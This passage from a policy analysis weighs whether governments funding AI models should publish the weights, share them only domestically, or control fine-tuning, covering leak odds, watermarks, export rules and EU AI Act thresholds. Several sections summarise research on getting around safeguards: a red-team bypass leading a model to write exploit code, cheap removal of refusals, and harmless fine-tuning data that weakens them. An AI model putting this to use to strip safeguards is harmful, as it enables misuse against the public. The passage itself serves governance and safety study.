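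The domestic developer might fail, however, or a foreign company might buy it. If others in the country hold copies of the weights, they can keep using the model in either case. The copies don't supply the next version or remove the need for foreign chips. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the United States hosts roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the EU only 5 to 6 per cent. A country that holds the weights but rents American machines still depends on the United States to run the model.

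American politicians have a similar worry about China. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees wanted to know whether companies had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the press release *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Their report (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026) finds that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading systems, and that no American open-weight model competes with them on both price and performance.

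The report's first main group of recommendations is to "Build the American Alternative". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The chairmen want the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to tell its agencies to use their products, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The story lists Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines as American makers of open-weight models, so all three could profit from the plan, perhaps for releases they would have made anyway.

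The chairmen's evidence also complicates the claim that weights bring independence. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China still consider American firms dependent even though they hold the Chinese weights. New licences oblige some large users to negotiate with the developer, and replacing a model built into a company's products can take months. The committees also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and an American open-weight model could well have the same weakness.

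### Outside checks for flaws

Baker argues that secrecy lets a company hide its mistakes and leaves customers to trust a brand. Mozilla developed Firefox with volunteers around the world, kept a public list of bugs and rewarded people who found security problems. Baker also saw how some of the largest software companies of the time worked internally, and says they put convenience and profit well before customers' safety.

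Weights are harder to inspect than Firefox's code, because a programmer can read a faulty line of code and propose a better one but can't read billions of numbers that way. Outsiders mostly have to test how the model behaves, and they can do much of that through a hosted service. The June suspension began with such a test, in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, which it could apply to every user at once. Anthropic, which sells hosted access, thought the flaw was too minor to justify the order, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

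Amazon is not a typical outsider, because it is Anthropic's main cloud provider. An independent researcher using a hosted model can run only the tests the operator allows, and usually can't examine the model's internal calculations. Tan and colleagues value open models partly because researchers can examine and alter these calculations. Researchers with the weights can also repeat an old test on exactly the same model, whereas the operator of a hosted model may have changed it since the earlier test.

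But weights alone don't make a model transparent. Baker concedes that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models don't learn how the developers chose the data and trained the models, even if they run them on their own machines. A funder that wants proper outside checks should therefore ask for documentation as well as weights. It could also require developers to give selected researchers access before release, while there is still time to fix the problems they find. The Centre for Future Generations suggests giving vetted researchers downloads of the most capable models, or letting them experiment in a closed environment that doesn't expose the weights.

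### Keeping a subsidised model from closing

A developer that intends to publish its model may change its mind if the model turns out to be valuable. By keeping the weights private, it can earn more than it needed to make the project worthwhile. Economists call this surplus a rent, and the public would have paid for part of it. Tan and colleagues note that companies such as Meta can stop releasing models, or tighten the licences of future ones, at any time.

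A change of owner can have the same effect. Baker gives the example of MySQL, a widely used open-source database. Its owners sold it to a larger company, which Oracle then bought. The founders distrusted Oracle's plans, and because the code was already public, they could continue developing it independently as MariaDB. Baker wants similar protection for publicly funded AI, with terms that still apply after a takeover or restructuring.

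However, having to share the weights may keep good developers from applying. Suppose that Heron, the model in the Larkfield example, costs 100 million euros to develop and the state offers 40 million. If Larkfield keeps the weights private, it expects to earn 90 million from customers, which leaves a profit of 30 million. If it has to publish them, it expects to earn only 50 million because other hosts will undercut it, which leaves a loss of 10 million. Larkfield would not apply unless the state raised its offer to at least 50 million.

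If the state offered 80 million instead, Larkfield would make 70 million with private weights and 30 million with public ones, so it would apply either way. The condition would then mostly remove profit beyond what Larkfield needs in order to apply. It should therefore deter companies less where the state covers most of the cost, as Japan appears to do with Noetra, than where the state adds a little to a company's own investment.

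Forced sharing can also reduce the effort a developer makes after it has won the subsidy. If another 10 million euros of work on Heron would bring in 15 million with private weights but only 6 million with public ones, Larkfield will do the work only if it can keep the weights private. A funder can require a minimum level of performance, but it's hard to write a contract that covers all the small improvements a company makes when it expects to profit from them.

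A release condition affects which companies apply as well as how many. A company that makes its money by selling access to its model has the most to lose, whereas one that earns it from chips, hosting or applications may welcome cheap models. The Centre for Future Generations reports that many smaller firms regard compulsory openness as a threat to their business, and it expects blanket requirements to meet sustained resistance. Those firms would of course prefer a subsidy without conditions. The EU and South Korea both attracted willing developers, but nobody knows which developers chose not to apply, so the better evidence comes from older sharing rules in biotechnology and semiconductors.

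Funders could use gentler incentives. Baker would pay more for openness above her minimum, and the Centre for Future Generations would give open proposals preference when the EU allocates computing time. A funder could also let the developer sell the model exclusively for a year before publishing it. The developer would keep much of the reward, but if national models become outdated as quickly as the Tony Blair Institute believes, the public would receive a model that few people still wanted.

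### What follows if the premises hold

If all five claims are true, a government that pays for a model should secure broad and dependable use of it. Many firms should be able to afford it, outsiders should be able to test it, and access should continue even if a foreign government orders it cut off or the developer is sold or goes bankrupt. But the five claims do not show that every firm needs the weights. The funding agreement could cap the price of hosted access. A public body could keep a copy of the weights and appoint a second host if the developer stopped serving customers. Researchers could get deeper access than ordinary users.

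Some uses do require a transfer of the weights, such as processing hospital records that must stay in the building, although one installation under contract might be enough. The broadest argument for publication is that it allows uses nobody has thought of yet. Baker recalls that after Meta's Llama became widely available in 2023, hobbyists got it to run on smaller and smaller devices, partly because they couldn't afford large ones. They had no contract with Meta and no business plan that would have won them vetted access. A government that wants this kind of experimentation has a better reason to require public weights than one that mainly wants reliable service for firms it can already name.

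## Whether weights can be shared with domestic firms only

Domestic-only release works only if the funder decides which firms are domestic and those firms keep the weights from everyone else for as long as the weights are valuable. Governments already define domestic firms in export control and investment law, though the definitions are untidy. Keeping the weights in the country gets harder with every firm that receives them.

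### Who counts as domestic

A funder could define a domestic firm by where it is registered, who owns it, where its computers are or which passports its staff hold. Registration is the easiest test to apply, but it is also the easiest to get round, because a foreign company can set up a local subsidiary. If the subsidiary's engineers share a network with head office, the weights may be abroad the same day. Some semiconductor consortia excluded foreign firms altogether, but a funder that did the same would still have to decide which firms count as foreign.

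An ownership test needs a threshold. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* describes an American rule of September 2025 that puts export restrictions on a company if firms on two government blacklists together own 50 per cent or more of it. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* reports that China announced a similar threshold for rare earth exports ten days later. The two governments suspended both rules for a year that November under a trade truce, but a funder could still use the same test.

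If the test combined the stakes of all foreign owners, a firm with three foreign investors holding 20 per cent each would count as foreign, even if none of them could direct it alone. A firm with one foreign investor holding 49 per cent would still count as domestic, although that investor probably has a board seat and can ask what the engineers are working on. A lower threshold would exclude the second firm, but also many startups that raised money abroad because they could not find it at home.

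A domestic firm can also come under foreign ownership after it receives the weights. China's commerce ministry covered this case in temporary rules for a list of sensitive technologies. Companies must register when a technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity, as well as when they sell or license the technology to a foreign party, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A funding agreement could require a firm to delete its copy before a foreign takeover, though the funder could not confirm the deletion.

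A firm that is domestic by any test may still have a factory in Vietnam or a research office in California. It may also employ foreigners at home, as Anthropic did when the American order of June 2026 barred the company's foreign staff from two of its models.

Weights are even harder to keep within the country when they are built into products. Japan wants its Noetra model to go into robots and machinery, and Japanese manufacturers sell many of their robots abroad. A robot that has to work without a network connection needs the weights on board, so the customer receives a copy with it. Encrypting the copy would stop most customers from extracting the weights, but perhaps not a determined competitor with a laboratory. Banning such exports would protect the weights better, but would deprive manufacturers of much of the programme's intended benefit.

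### Motif and its foreign investors

In South Korea, concern about foreign owners seems to have come up even though the developers were publishing their weights. Motif Technologies, a startup that the government dropped from its national tournament in August 2026, had fewer than 30 staff and $17 million in funding raised. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for its model, Motif 3, cost about $15 million. Motif 3 scored 47 on a composite benchmark index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the three surviving teams scored 37, 35 and 31, according to The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026).

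Kan and colleagues heard that the expert reviewers worried that Motif's technology could go abroad through its foreign investors. They found this puzzling because, by their account, the teams had to publish everything anyway. Their report is second-hand but consistent with Motif's own account. Kim (2026), in *Despite Issuing a 6-Page Statement*, reports that Motif said it had to answer during the expert evaluation whether its major voting shareholders included foreign capital or overseas companies. Motif asked the government how this had affected its score, but the agency handling the appeal replied to its six-page statement with only the word "Dismissed".

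In the official explanation, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myeong praised Motif's technical ability but said it had done less well on usability and applicability, according to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?*. He did not mention investors.

The scores suggest that the investors did not decide the result. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports that Motif received 27.1 of 35 points from the experts and 14.1 of 25 from users, for a total of 65.8. In scores the ministry published later, LG AI Research came third with 69.0 and had the highest expert score, 29.5 (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*). If the experts had also given Motif 29.5, its total would have been 68.2, and it would still have come last. The panel of ten also discarded the highest and lowest scores before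 averaging, which limited how far one worried reviewer could lower the average. The question about shareholders may have lowered Motif's score, but the published totals don't show by how much.

If the reviewers did have this fear, it made little sense for the weights themselves, since anyone, including foreign investors, could download Motif 3 in July. It makes more sense for what the company still has after publication, such as its engineers' experience and its unfinished next model. A government may reasonably prefer to fund a company that foreigners are unlikely to take over, but this doesn't keep published weights in the country. It may even drive a company abroad. Kan and colleagues think Motif may now have to leave Korea to find the money and chips it needs.

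### Two models that leaked

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights for research only, and approved applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry case by case. A week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta had some copies and links taken down, but the models kept circulating. By July Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access, though that figure does not show how many people held the weights when they leaked.

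Mistral shared a model with a much smaller group, and it still leaked. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled Mistral's. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model. He said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version. Mensch described the recipients only as a few selected customers, so the exact number is not public.

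In Mistral's case, and probably in Meta's, someone with permission to use the file leaked it, so a stronger defence against hackers would not have helped. But these two cases don't show how often shared weights leak, because nobody reports it when a company shares weights and no partner leaks them. Both companies also handed over ordinary files that the recipient could copy, and a state programme could require stricter controls.

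### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that *n* firms hold the weights and that each has the same probability *p* of leaking them in any one year, independently of the others. A firm avoids a leak for one year with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* firms avoid one for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

Over three years, this gives:

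| Holders of the weights | Each leaks with probability 0.1% a year | Each leaks with probability 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 17% |
| 40 | 11% | 70% |
| 400 | 70% | over 99.9% |

The consortium in the Larkfield example has six holders, and Noetra has a little over 40 shareholders. The risk of a leak depends on the number of places that hold a copy, which may be much larger than the number of firms in the programme. If each of 40 firms installs the model for nine customers, the number of holders rises from 40 to 400. Even if each holder has only a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak per year, this raises the overall chance of a leak from 11 to 70 per cent.

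Nobody has good data on *p*, and the two rates in the table are only illustrations. But a rate of 0.1 per cent means a firm would leak the weights about once in a thousand years, which is a demanding standard for an ordinary manufacturer. Keeping the three-year risk below 5 per cent with 400 holders would require each firm's annual chance of a leak to be no more than about one in 23,000.

The assumption that firms leak independently is doubtful, and it could make the estimate too high or too low. If all the firms run the model on the same software, one flaw may expose every copy at once. Leaks then come in clusters, which lowers the chance of any leak for a given *p*. In the extreme case where either all 40 firms leak or none does, a rate of 1 per cent a year gives a three-year risk of about 3 per cent.

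But a thief needs only one copy and will look for the firm that guards it worst. If 39 firms each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak every year and one careless firm has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one leak over three years is 54 per cent, against 11 per cent if all 40 were careful. The thief can also try the next firm after failing at the first, so the risk at one firm depends on how well the others are protected. The funder would therefore do better to check the weakest firm's security than the group's average.

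The timing of a leak matters too. If 40 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of a leak in the first year is 33 per cent. If competitors would no longer want the model after that year, the country has about a two in three chance of keeping its commercial advantage. The safety risk lasts longer, because a model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after a better model appears.

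### What security standards would change

A funding agreement could require every recipient to meet a security standard before it gets the weights. If the standard cut each firm's yearly risk of a leak from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the risk of at least one leak among 40 firms over three years would fall from 70 to 11 per cent.

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describe five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most determined operations of the most capable states. They advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Domestic-only release necessarily puts the weights on more systems and gives more people access, so a security standard would have to make up for the added risk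 at each site.

A firm can help protect the weights by limiting how much data can leave the machine that runs the model, because written answers take up very little space compared with the weights. If the machine can send out only one gigabyte a day, copying a file the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would take more than two months, which gives the firm time to notice. The limit does not stop an employee who can plug in a memory stick, so the firm also has to control who gets near the machine.

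Some chips can decrypt the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware, so a firm can run the model without ever having a readable copy. This would have made the Miqu leak much harder. However, a firm that can't read the weights can't freely alter them either, and letting firms alter them was much of the reason for sharing them. The arrangement begins to resemble hosted access on the customer's premises.

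Strict standards also favour large firms. Pell, the small maker of hospital software in the Larkfield example, would have to pay for audits and guarded machines, and so would each hospital that installed its product. A bank or a telephone company already has most of this. A standard strict enough to protect the weights could therefore exclude many of the small firms the government wanted to help. A more lenient standard would admit Pell but leave the risk per firm almost unchanged.

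### Marks that identify a leaker

A developer can also give each recipient a different copy. It might change a small share of the weights in a secret pattern, by too little to affect the model's answers, or train each copy to give an odd reply to its own secret prompt. If a copy appears online, the developer can look for the pattern or try the prompts to identify which firm received it.

Mensch described Miqu, the leaked version, as watermarked and said that a customer's employee had leaked it. He did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the employee. The watermark did not deter the employee, who may not have known about it. A watermark can only deter people who know it exists, so a funder should tell recipients that their copies are watermarked while keeping the method secret.

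A mark identifies the firm that received the file, not the person who leaked it, and if a hacker stole the file, that firm is the victim. Someone who obtains two copies can compare them to find where they differ, then average them to blur both marks. Further training may also weaken a mark. Even a perfect mark helps only after the leak, when the developer can sue the firm or cut it off from the next model. Mistral did not get Miqu back, and Mensch commented on the page where the files were posted, suggesting that the uploader might consider giving credit.

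### China's draft export controls

A government can also forbid recipients to send the weights abroad. Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models since June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in the country. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft much closer to light registration, which is open for public comment until 15 November.

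The draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. It could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more weights, or with certain world-leading abilities, and it would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Two well-known models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, exceed the size threshold. The ministry gave preventing misuse as one reason for the controls, and mentioned systems that write and modify malicious software on their own (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*).

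Under the draft, installing a restricted model on machines abroad counts as an export, but letting foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface does not. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that using a service is different from receiving the technology behind it. The ministry offers a nearly automatic licence for a company's own cloud abroad, which eases the problem of overseas offices. 央视新闻 reports that the draft does not cover lightweight versions that run on a user's device. A small model inside an exported product could therefore probably go abroad without a licence.

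The draft is surprisingly lenient about publication. The controls don't cover technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers, because no export rule could bring it back. New open releases get the same nearly automatic licence. A company might need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, but only a nearly automatic one to publish the model for anyone to use. The ministry says it wants to support open-source development, and officials at least learn through the licence what a company is about to release. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration to release models openly and license them abroad. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as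 usual".

So even China, which has strong powers over its companies, is not proposing to keep open-weight models at home. Its draft is better suited to a developer that holds its own weights and serves foreign users from its own machines. Under the temporary rules, companies judge for themselves whether they must register a transfer. The ministry can watch a few famous developers closely, but if it gave a restricted model to 400 manufacturers, it would depend on each of them to judge correctly every time an engineer abroad asked for the file.

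China could claim authority over copies that had already left the country. It did this for rare earths in October 2025, when it required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before moving certain materials between two other countries, as White & Case describe. Such a rule would be harder to enforce for weights, because customs officers can stop a shipment of rare earths at a port, but a file can be copied to another country without passing through one.

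## Who controls fine-tuning once the weights are handed over

A firm can keep its copy of the weights secure and still fine-tune the model into something its developer would never have released. A host that sells fine-tuning as a service has several ways to prevent or correct this, but a developer loses most of them when it hands over the weights.

| What a host can do | What remains after a transfer |
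|---|---|
| Screen the training data | Nothing; the firm chooses its data in private |
| Test the altered model | The firm can run the tests, but has to do so only if a contract or law requires it |
| Refuse a customer | The developer can refuse to hand over the file, unless the weights are public |
| Repair a fault | The developer can offer a new version, which each holder may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can stop supplying copies, but existing ones keep working |

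Repairs depend on voluntary adoption, as Tse and colleagues note. A firm may have good reasons to delay, because the updated weights don't include its own fine-tuning, and it would have to repeat that work and check the result again. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a safety patch that needs no further training and fits models that other people have already fine-tuned. The study covers 14 small public models, including some whose makers removed the refusals on purpose and are unlikely to install the patch.

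### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Screening the training data looks like the host's most useful control. If a customer's examples include instructions for making a bomb, the host can refuse to run the job. But harmless examples, which a filter for toxic content would not remove, can also weaken a model's refusals. Qi and co-authors reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) credits them and three later groups with showing that as few as 100 harmless examples can do severe damage.

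Later studies found the same effect in newer models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion. The training data was 14,624 pairs of everyday instructions and answers from each of two public collections, with no safety-related questions. The models became less safe, and their safety test results became less consistent. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the safeguards of a Gemma model and a Llama model, though less than harmful data did.

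*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the largest figure. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the share of successful attempts to get harmful answers from single digits to as much as 87 per cent. The models could still recognise a harmful request but no longer refused it. The 87 per cent is the worst case, and the researchers had selected the recordings by a measure of proximity, so a firm that uses its own data without selecting it this way may see a smaller effect.

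*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) matters most for countries that want models in their own languages. It covers hundreds of fine-tuned models from three families, in nine languages. Fine-tuning on harmless data with much the same meaning affected safety differently depending on the language of the data and of the test. These changes in safety were largely unrelated to changes in general ability. A firm could therefore miss the damage if it only checked whether its model had improved at its job, or if it tested refusals only in English. The Centre for Future Generations also warns in *Beyond the binary* (2025) that standard evaluations often miss such damage.

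In these later studies, the open text models fine-tuned on harmless data had at most 8 billion weights. The EU is paying for one with at least 400 billion, which may not lose as much. Some of the researchers were also proposing a remedy, which gave them a reason to stress the problem. But the effect has appeared in several model families and with very different kinds of data, so a funder should expect it until tests on the funded model show otherwise.

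If fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, testing the altered model is more useful than screening the data. A host that screened a set of maths problems would approve it, and would discover the weakened refusals only by testing the result. Any firm with the weights can run the same tests. A funder can therefore replace the host's oversight fairly well by contract, requiring recipients to repeat a set of safety tests after each round of fine-tuning, in every language they serve. It could also recommend a gentler training method, such as the one in *RefusalGuard*, which preserved far more of the refusals while the models still did well on the maths. Such terms help with firms that want the safeguards to work, but not with anyone who removes them deliberately.

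### A chain of three firms

Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. Suppose Larkfield, the developer in the earlier example, gives the weights of its model Heron to firm A, which fine-tunes them on personnel documents. Firm B merges A's version with another Heron derivative that is better at a second language, combining the weights of the two models, for instance by averaging them. Firm C buys the merged model and sells it to employers as a tool for ranking job applicants.

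Larkfield's first means of control is Heron's licence. If the licence only forbids certain uses, A has agreed to it but B and C may never have seen it. Developers therefore add terms about passing the model on. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which lists forbidden uses.

B has to check the terms of both models it merges, because they may differ even within one model family. An appendix to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of several open-weight models, lists three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models under a permissive licence and a smaller one under a licence for non-commercial use only. If B's second model came with a non-commercial licence, C could not lawfully sell the result. If an earlier user had wrongly relabelled that model as permissive, B might drop Larkfield's restrictions without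 knowing they existed.

Even when every firm passes the terms on, somebody has to notice a breach and act on it. A platform that hosts derivatives can do this. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a fine-tuned model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Its staff argued that people were using the model for political purposes, which the licence of one of the components behind it did not allow. The case shows that an upstream licence can be enough to get a derivative taken down. It also shows that use restrictions can suppress political expression, which is a reason for a government funder to keep them narrow. If C runs the model on its own machines, no platform is involved, and Larkfield may never learn of the product.

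Larkfield has more control over A through a direct contract than through a general licence. The contract can require A to keep records, run safety tests, accept inspections and ask permission before passing the weights on. But it does not bind B, which has not signed it. Larkfield can oblige A to impose the same terms on B, and B on C, but it depends on A to enforce them against its own customer. A ban on passing the weights on would be simpler to police, but it would prevent B and C from making anything with the model.

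The funder's main leverage is the next payment. South Korea reviews its teams about every six months and Japan plans yearly reviews, so both governments have regular chances to stop paying. They could make further payments conditional on the developer writing pass-on terms and pursuing breaches. The threat of losing funding puts no pressure on B or C unless they also receive public money, and it ends with the last instalment, while the weights remain in use. Larkfield can similarly refuse to give the next version of Heron to a firm that broke the terms. That could matter a good deal to A if models become outdated quickly, but it works only if Larkfield chooses who gets the weights. If the next version is public, A can simply download it.

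### How often licence terms disappear

Licence terms meant to carry over to derivative models work only if the people who make those models keep them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Among 320,065 links between a model and its derivative, the licence changed in about 15 per cent. About 84 per cent of these changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive company licences to permissive ones and to "copyleft" ones, which require derivatives to keep the same terms. When derivatives of Gemma changed licence, they most often ended up under Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive software licences without Gemma's list of forbidden uses.

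The average of 15 per cent may understate the problem, because most of the licences that developers report are Apache 2.0 or MIT, and the developer of a derivative can keep either without giving anything up. Licence changes could well be more common among models whose licences restrict use. A derivative's model card, the page that describes the model, is also about half as long as its parent's on average. The derivative's developer would normally use this page to record what it changed and whether it tested the result.

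Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into finished software, which is firm C's part of the chain. They found that the model's licence conflicted with the application's in 128,568 of 362,424 links (35.5 per cent). When the model had a special AI licence, the application kept a licence of that kind in only 0.4 per cent of links.

These figures probably overstate actual breaches. An application may have its own licence as long as it also includes the model's terms, and a program that only tells the user's computer to download Gemma from Google doesn't distribute Gemma. The count also depends heavily on which rules define a conflict. Under the EU's compatibility rules, which were not written for AI licences, the rate falls to 3.2 per cent. Jewitt and colleagues found that choosing a different licence would have resolved 86.4 per cent of the conflicts,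 which suggests that most developers were careless rather than trying to escape the terms.

Large companies are also careless with licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 items that leading organisations had published on Hugging Face under permissive licences. These licences require little beyond keeping the licence text and the copyright notice, but only seven items had both. None of the 116 items from Google or the 133 from Meta did.

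A missing label doesn't necessarily free C from Larkfield's terms, but C can hardly follow terms it has never seen. It is also unclear how far courts would enforce the terms. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats the loss of behavioural restrictions along a chain as a licence conflict, but notes that the law is unsettled on how copyleft software rules apply to AI models. A funder that relies on pass-on terms should therefore pay someone to check derivatives regularly.

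### The EU's one-third rule

Legislation can impose duties on firms that have signed no agreement. The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most advanced models, must also test for those dangers and reduce them. But the Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this.

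Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model. The new provider then has to document only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

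Suppose that Heron uses 40 billion weights for each token, or fragment of a word, and that Larkfield trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is six operations per active weight per token, which gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A third of that is 1.2 × 10²⁴. If firm A fine-tunes Heron on 10 million tokens, it uses

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations,

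which is 500,000 times less than the threshold. To cross it, A would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens. If A used only 100 examples of 500 tokens each, it would be 100 million times below the threshold, though studies have found that 100 examples can be enough to damage a model's safeguards.

If A doesn't know Heron's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 14,000 times the compute A used to train on its 10 million tokens. Firm B needs no training if it averages two sets of weights, and firm C doesn't change the model. So none of the three becomes a provider of the model under the compute test, even if C's product no longer refuses most of the requests Heron would refuse.

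The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most adaptations should fall below the compute threshold, so that developers can build on existing models without much regulatory burden. The rule is also predictable, because a firm can work out its compute before it starts. Compute is a reasonable guide to whether a firm has made what amounts to a new model, and so should write new documentation, but it is a very poor guide to whether the firm has weakened the safeguards.

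The compute figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle decide that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The guidelines are also not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a firm that reads the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it has no duties as a model provider.

The rule also treats the same change differently depending on who makes it. If Larkfield fine-tunes Heron, the Commission regards the result as the same model, and Larkfield's duties continue however little compute it used. If A makes the same change to its own copy, nobody has to update the documentation for A's version.

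The one-third rule still appears to stand. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* presents the guidelines of 18 July 2025 as current. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a survey by the law firm Mayer Brown of the July 2026 amendments to the Act and the new guidance, mentions no change to the rule. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later and has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

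Firm C may have duties for a different reason. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it repurposes a general system for a high-risk use such as recruiting. The amount of compute doesn't matter here. From 2 December 2027, C will have to manage the risks of its product and make sure it is accurate, robust and open to human oversight. If C sold the same model as a general office assistant, these rules might not apply.

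CERRE also suggests that regulators list the kinds of change that can affect a high-risk system's compliance, including fine-tuning on different data and altering filters. A funder's contracts could require new tests after any change on such a list, regardless of how much compute the change used. CERRE, whose project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, warns that too low a threshold could turn many ordinary users of general systems into providers of high-risk ones. A contract that required only repeat safety tests would be much less of a burden.

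### The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models

The Act reduces the duties of developers that publish their models under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and foreign developers don't need a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Heron is below that level, but a much larger subsidised model might not be.

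The missing documentation could help Firm A, because it would describe Heron's abilities, limits and training data. A funder that wants careful fine-tuning should therefore ask for this documentation even where the Act does not require it.

To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. This rules out research-only licences and those that require large users to get separate permission, as Moonshot's does for Kimi K3. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions don't single out particular groups. It would probably allow a ban on helping with biological weapons, but not a general ban on political uses.

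Domestic-only release would probably not qualify either. The Commission lets developers verify users' identities, but not discriminate unfairly between them, for example by country of origin. If Larkfield were in the EU, it would therefore have to write more documentation for giving Heron to 40 domestic firms than for giving it to everyone.

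## How safeguards fare after release, and how much risk it adds

A contract can require a firm to retest a model after fine-tuning it, but it won't stop people who want to remove the model's refusals. The harm they can do with a released model depends on how easily they can remove its safeguards, and on whether the modified model is more useful to them than models they can already download.

### Why safeguards rarely last

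Filters, logs and account bans don't apply to copies of a model that other people run, because their requests don't pass through the developer's machines. The released model still refuses dangerous requests, but its training to do so is shallow. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text. Its developer then teaches it to refuse by fine-tuning it on far fewer examples. This changes how the model responds but mostly leaves in place the knowledge it would need to answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities. An attacker can therefore remove the refusals with much less training than it would take to teach the model something new.

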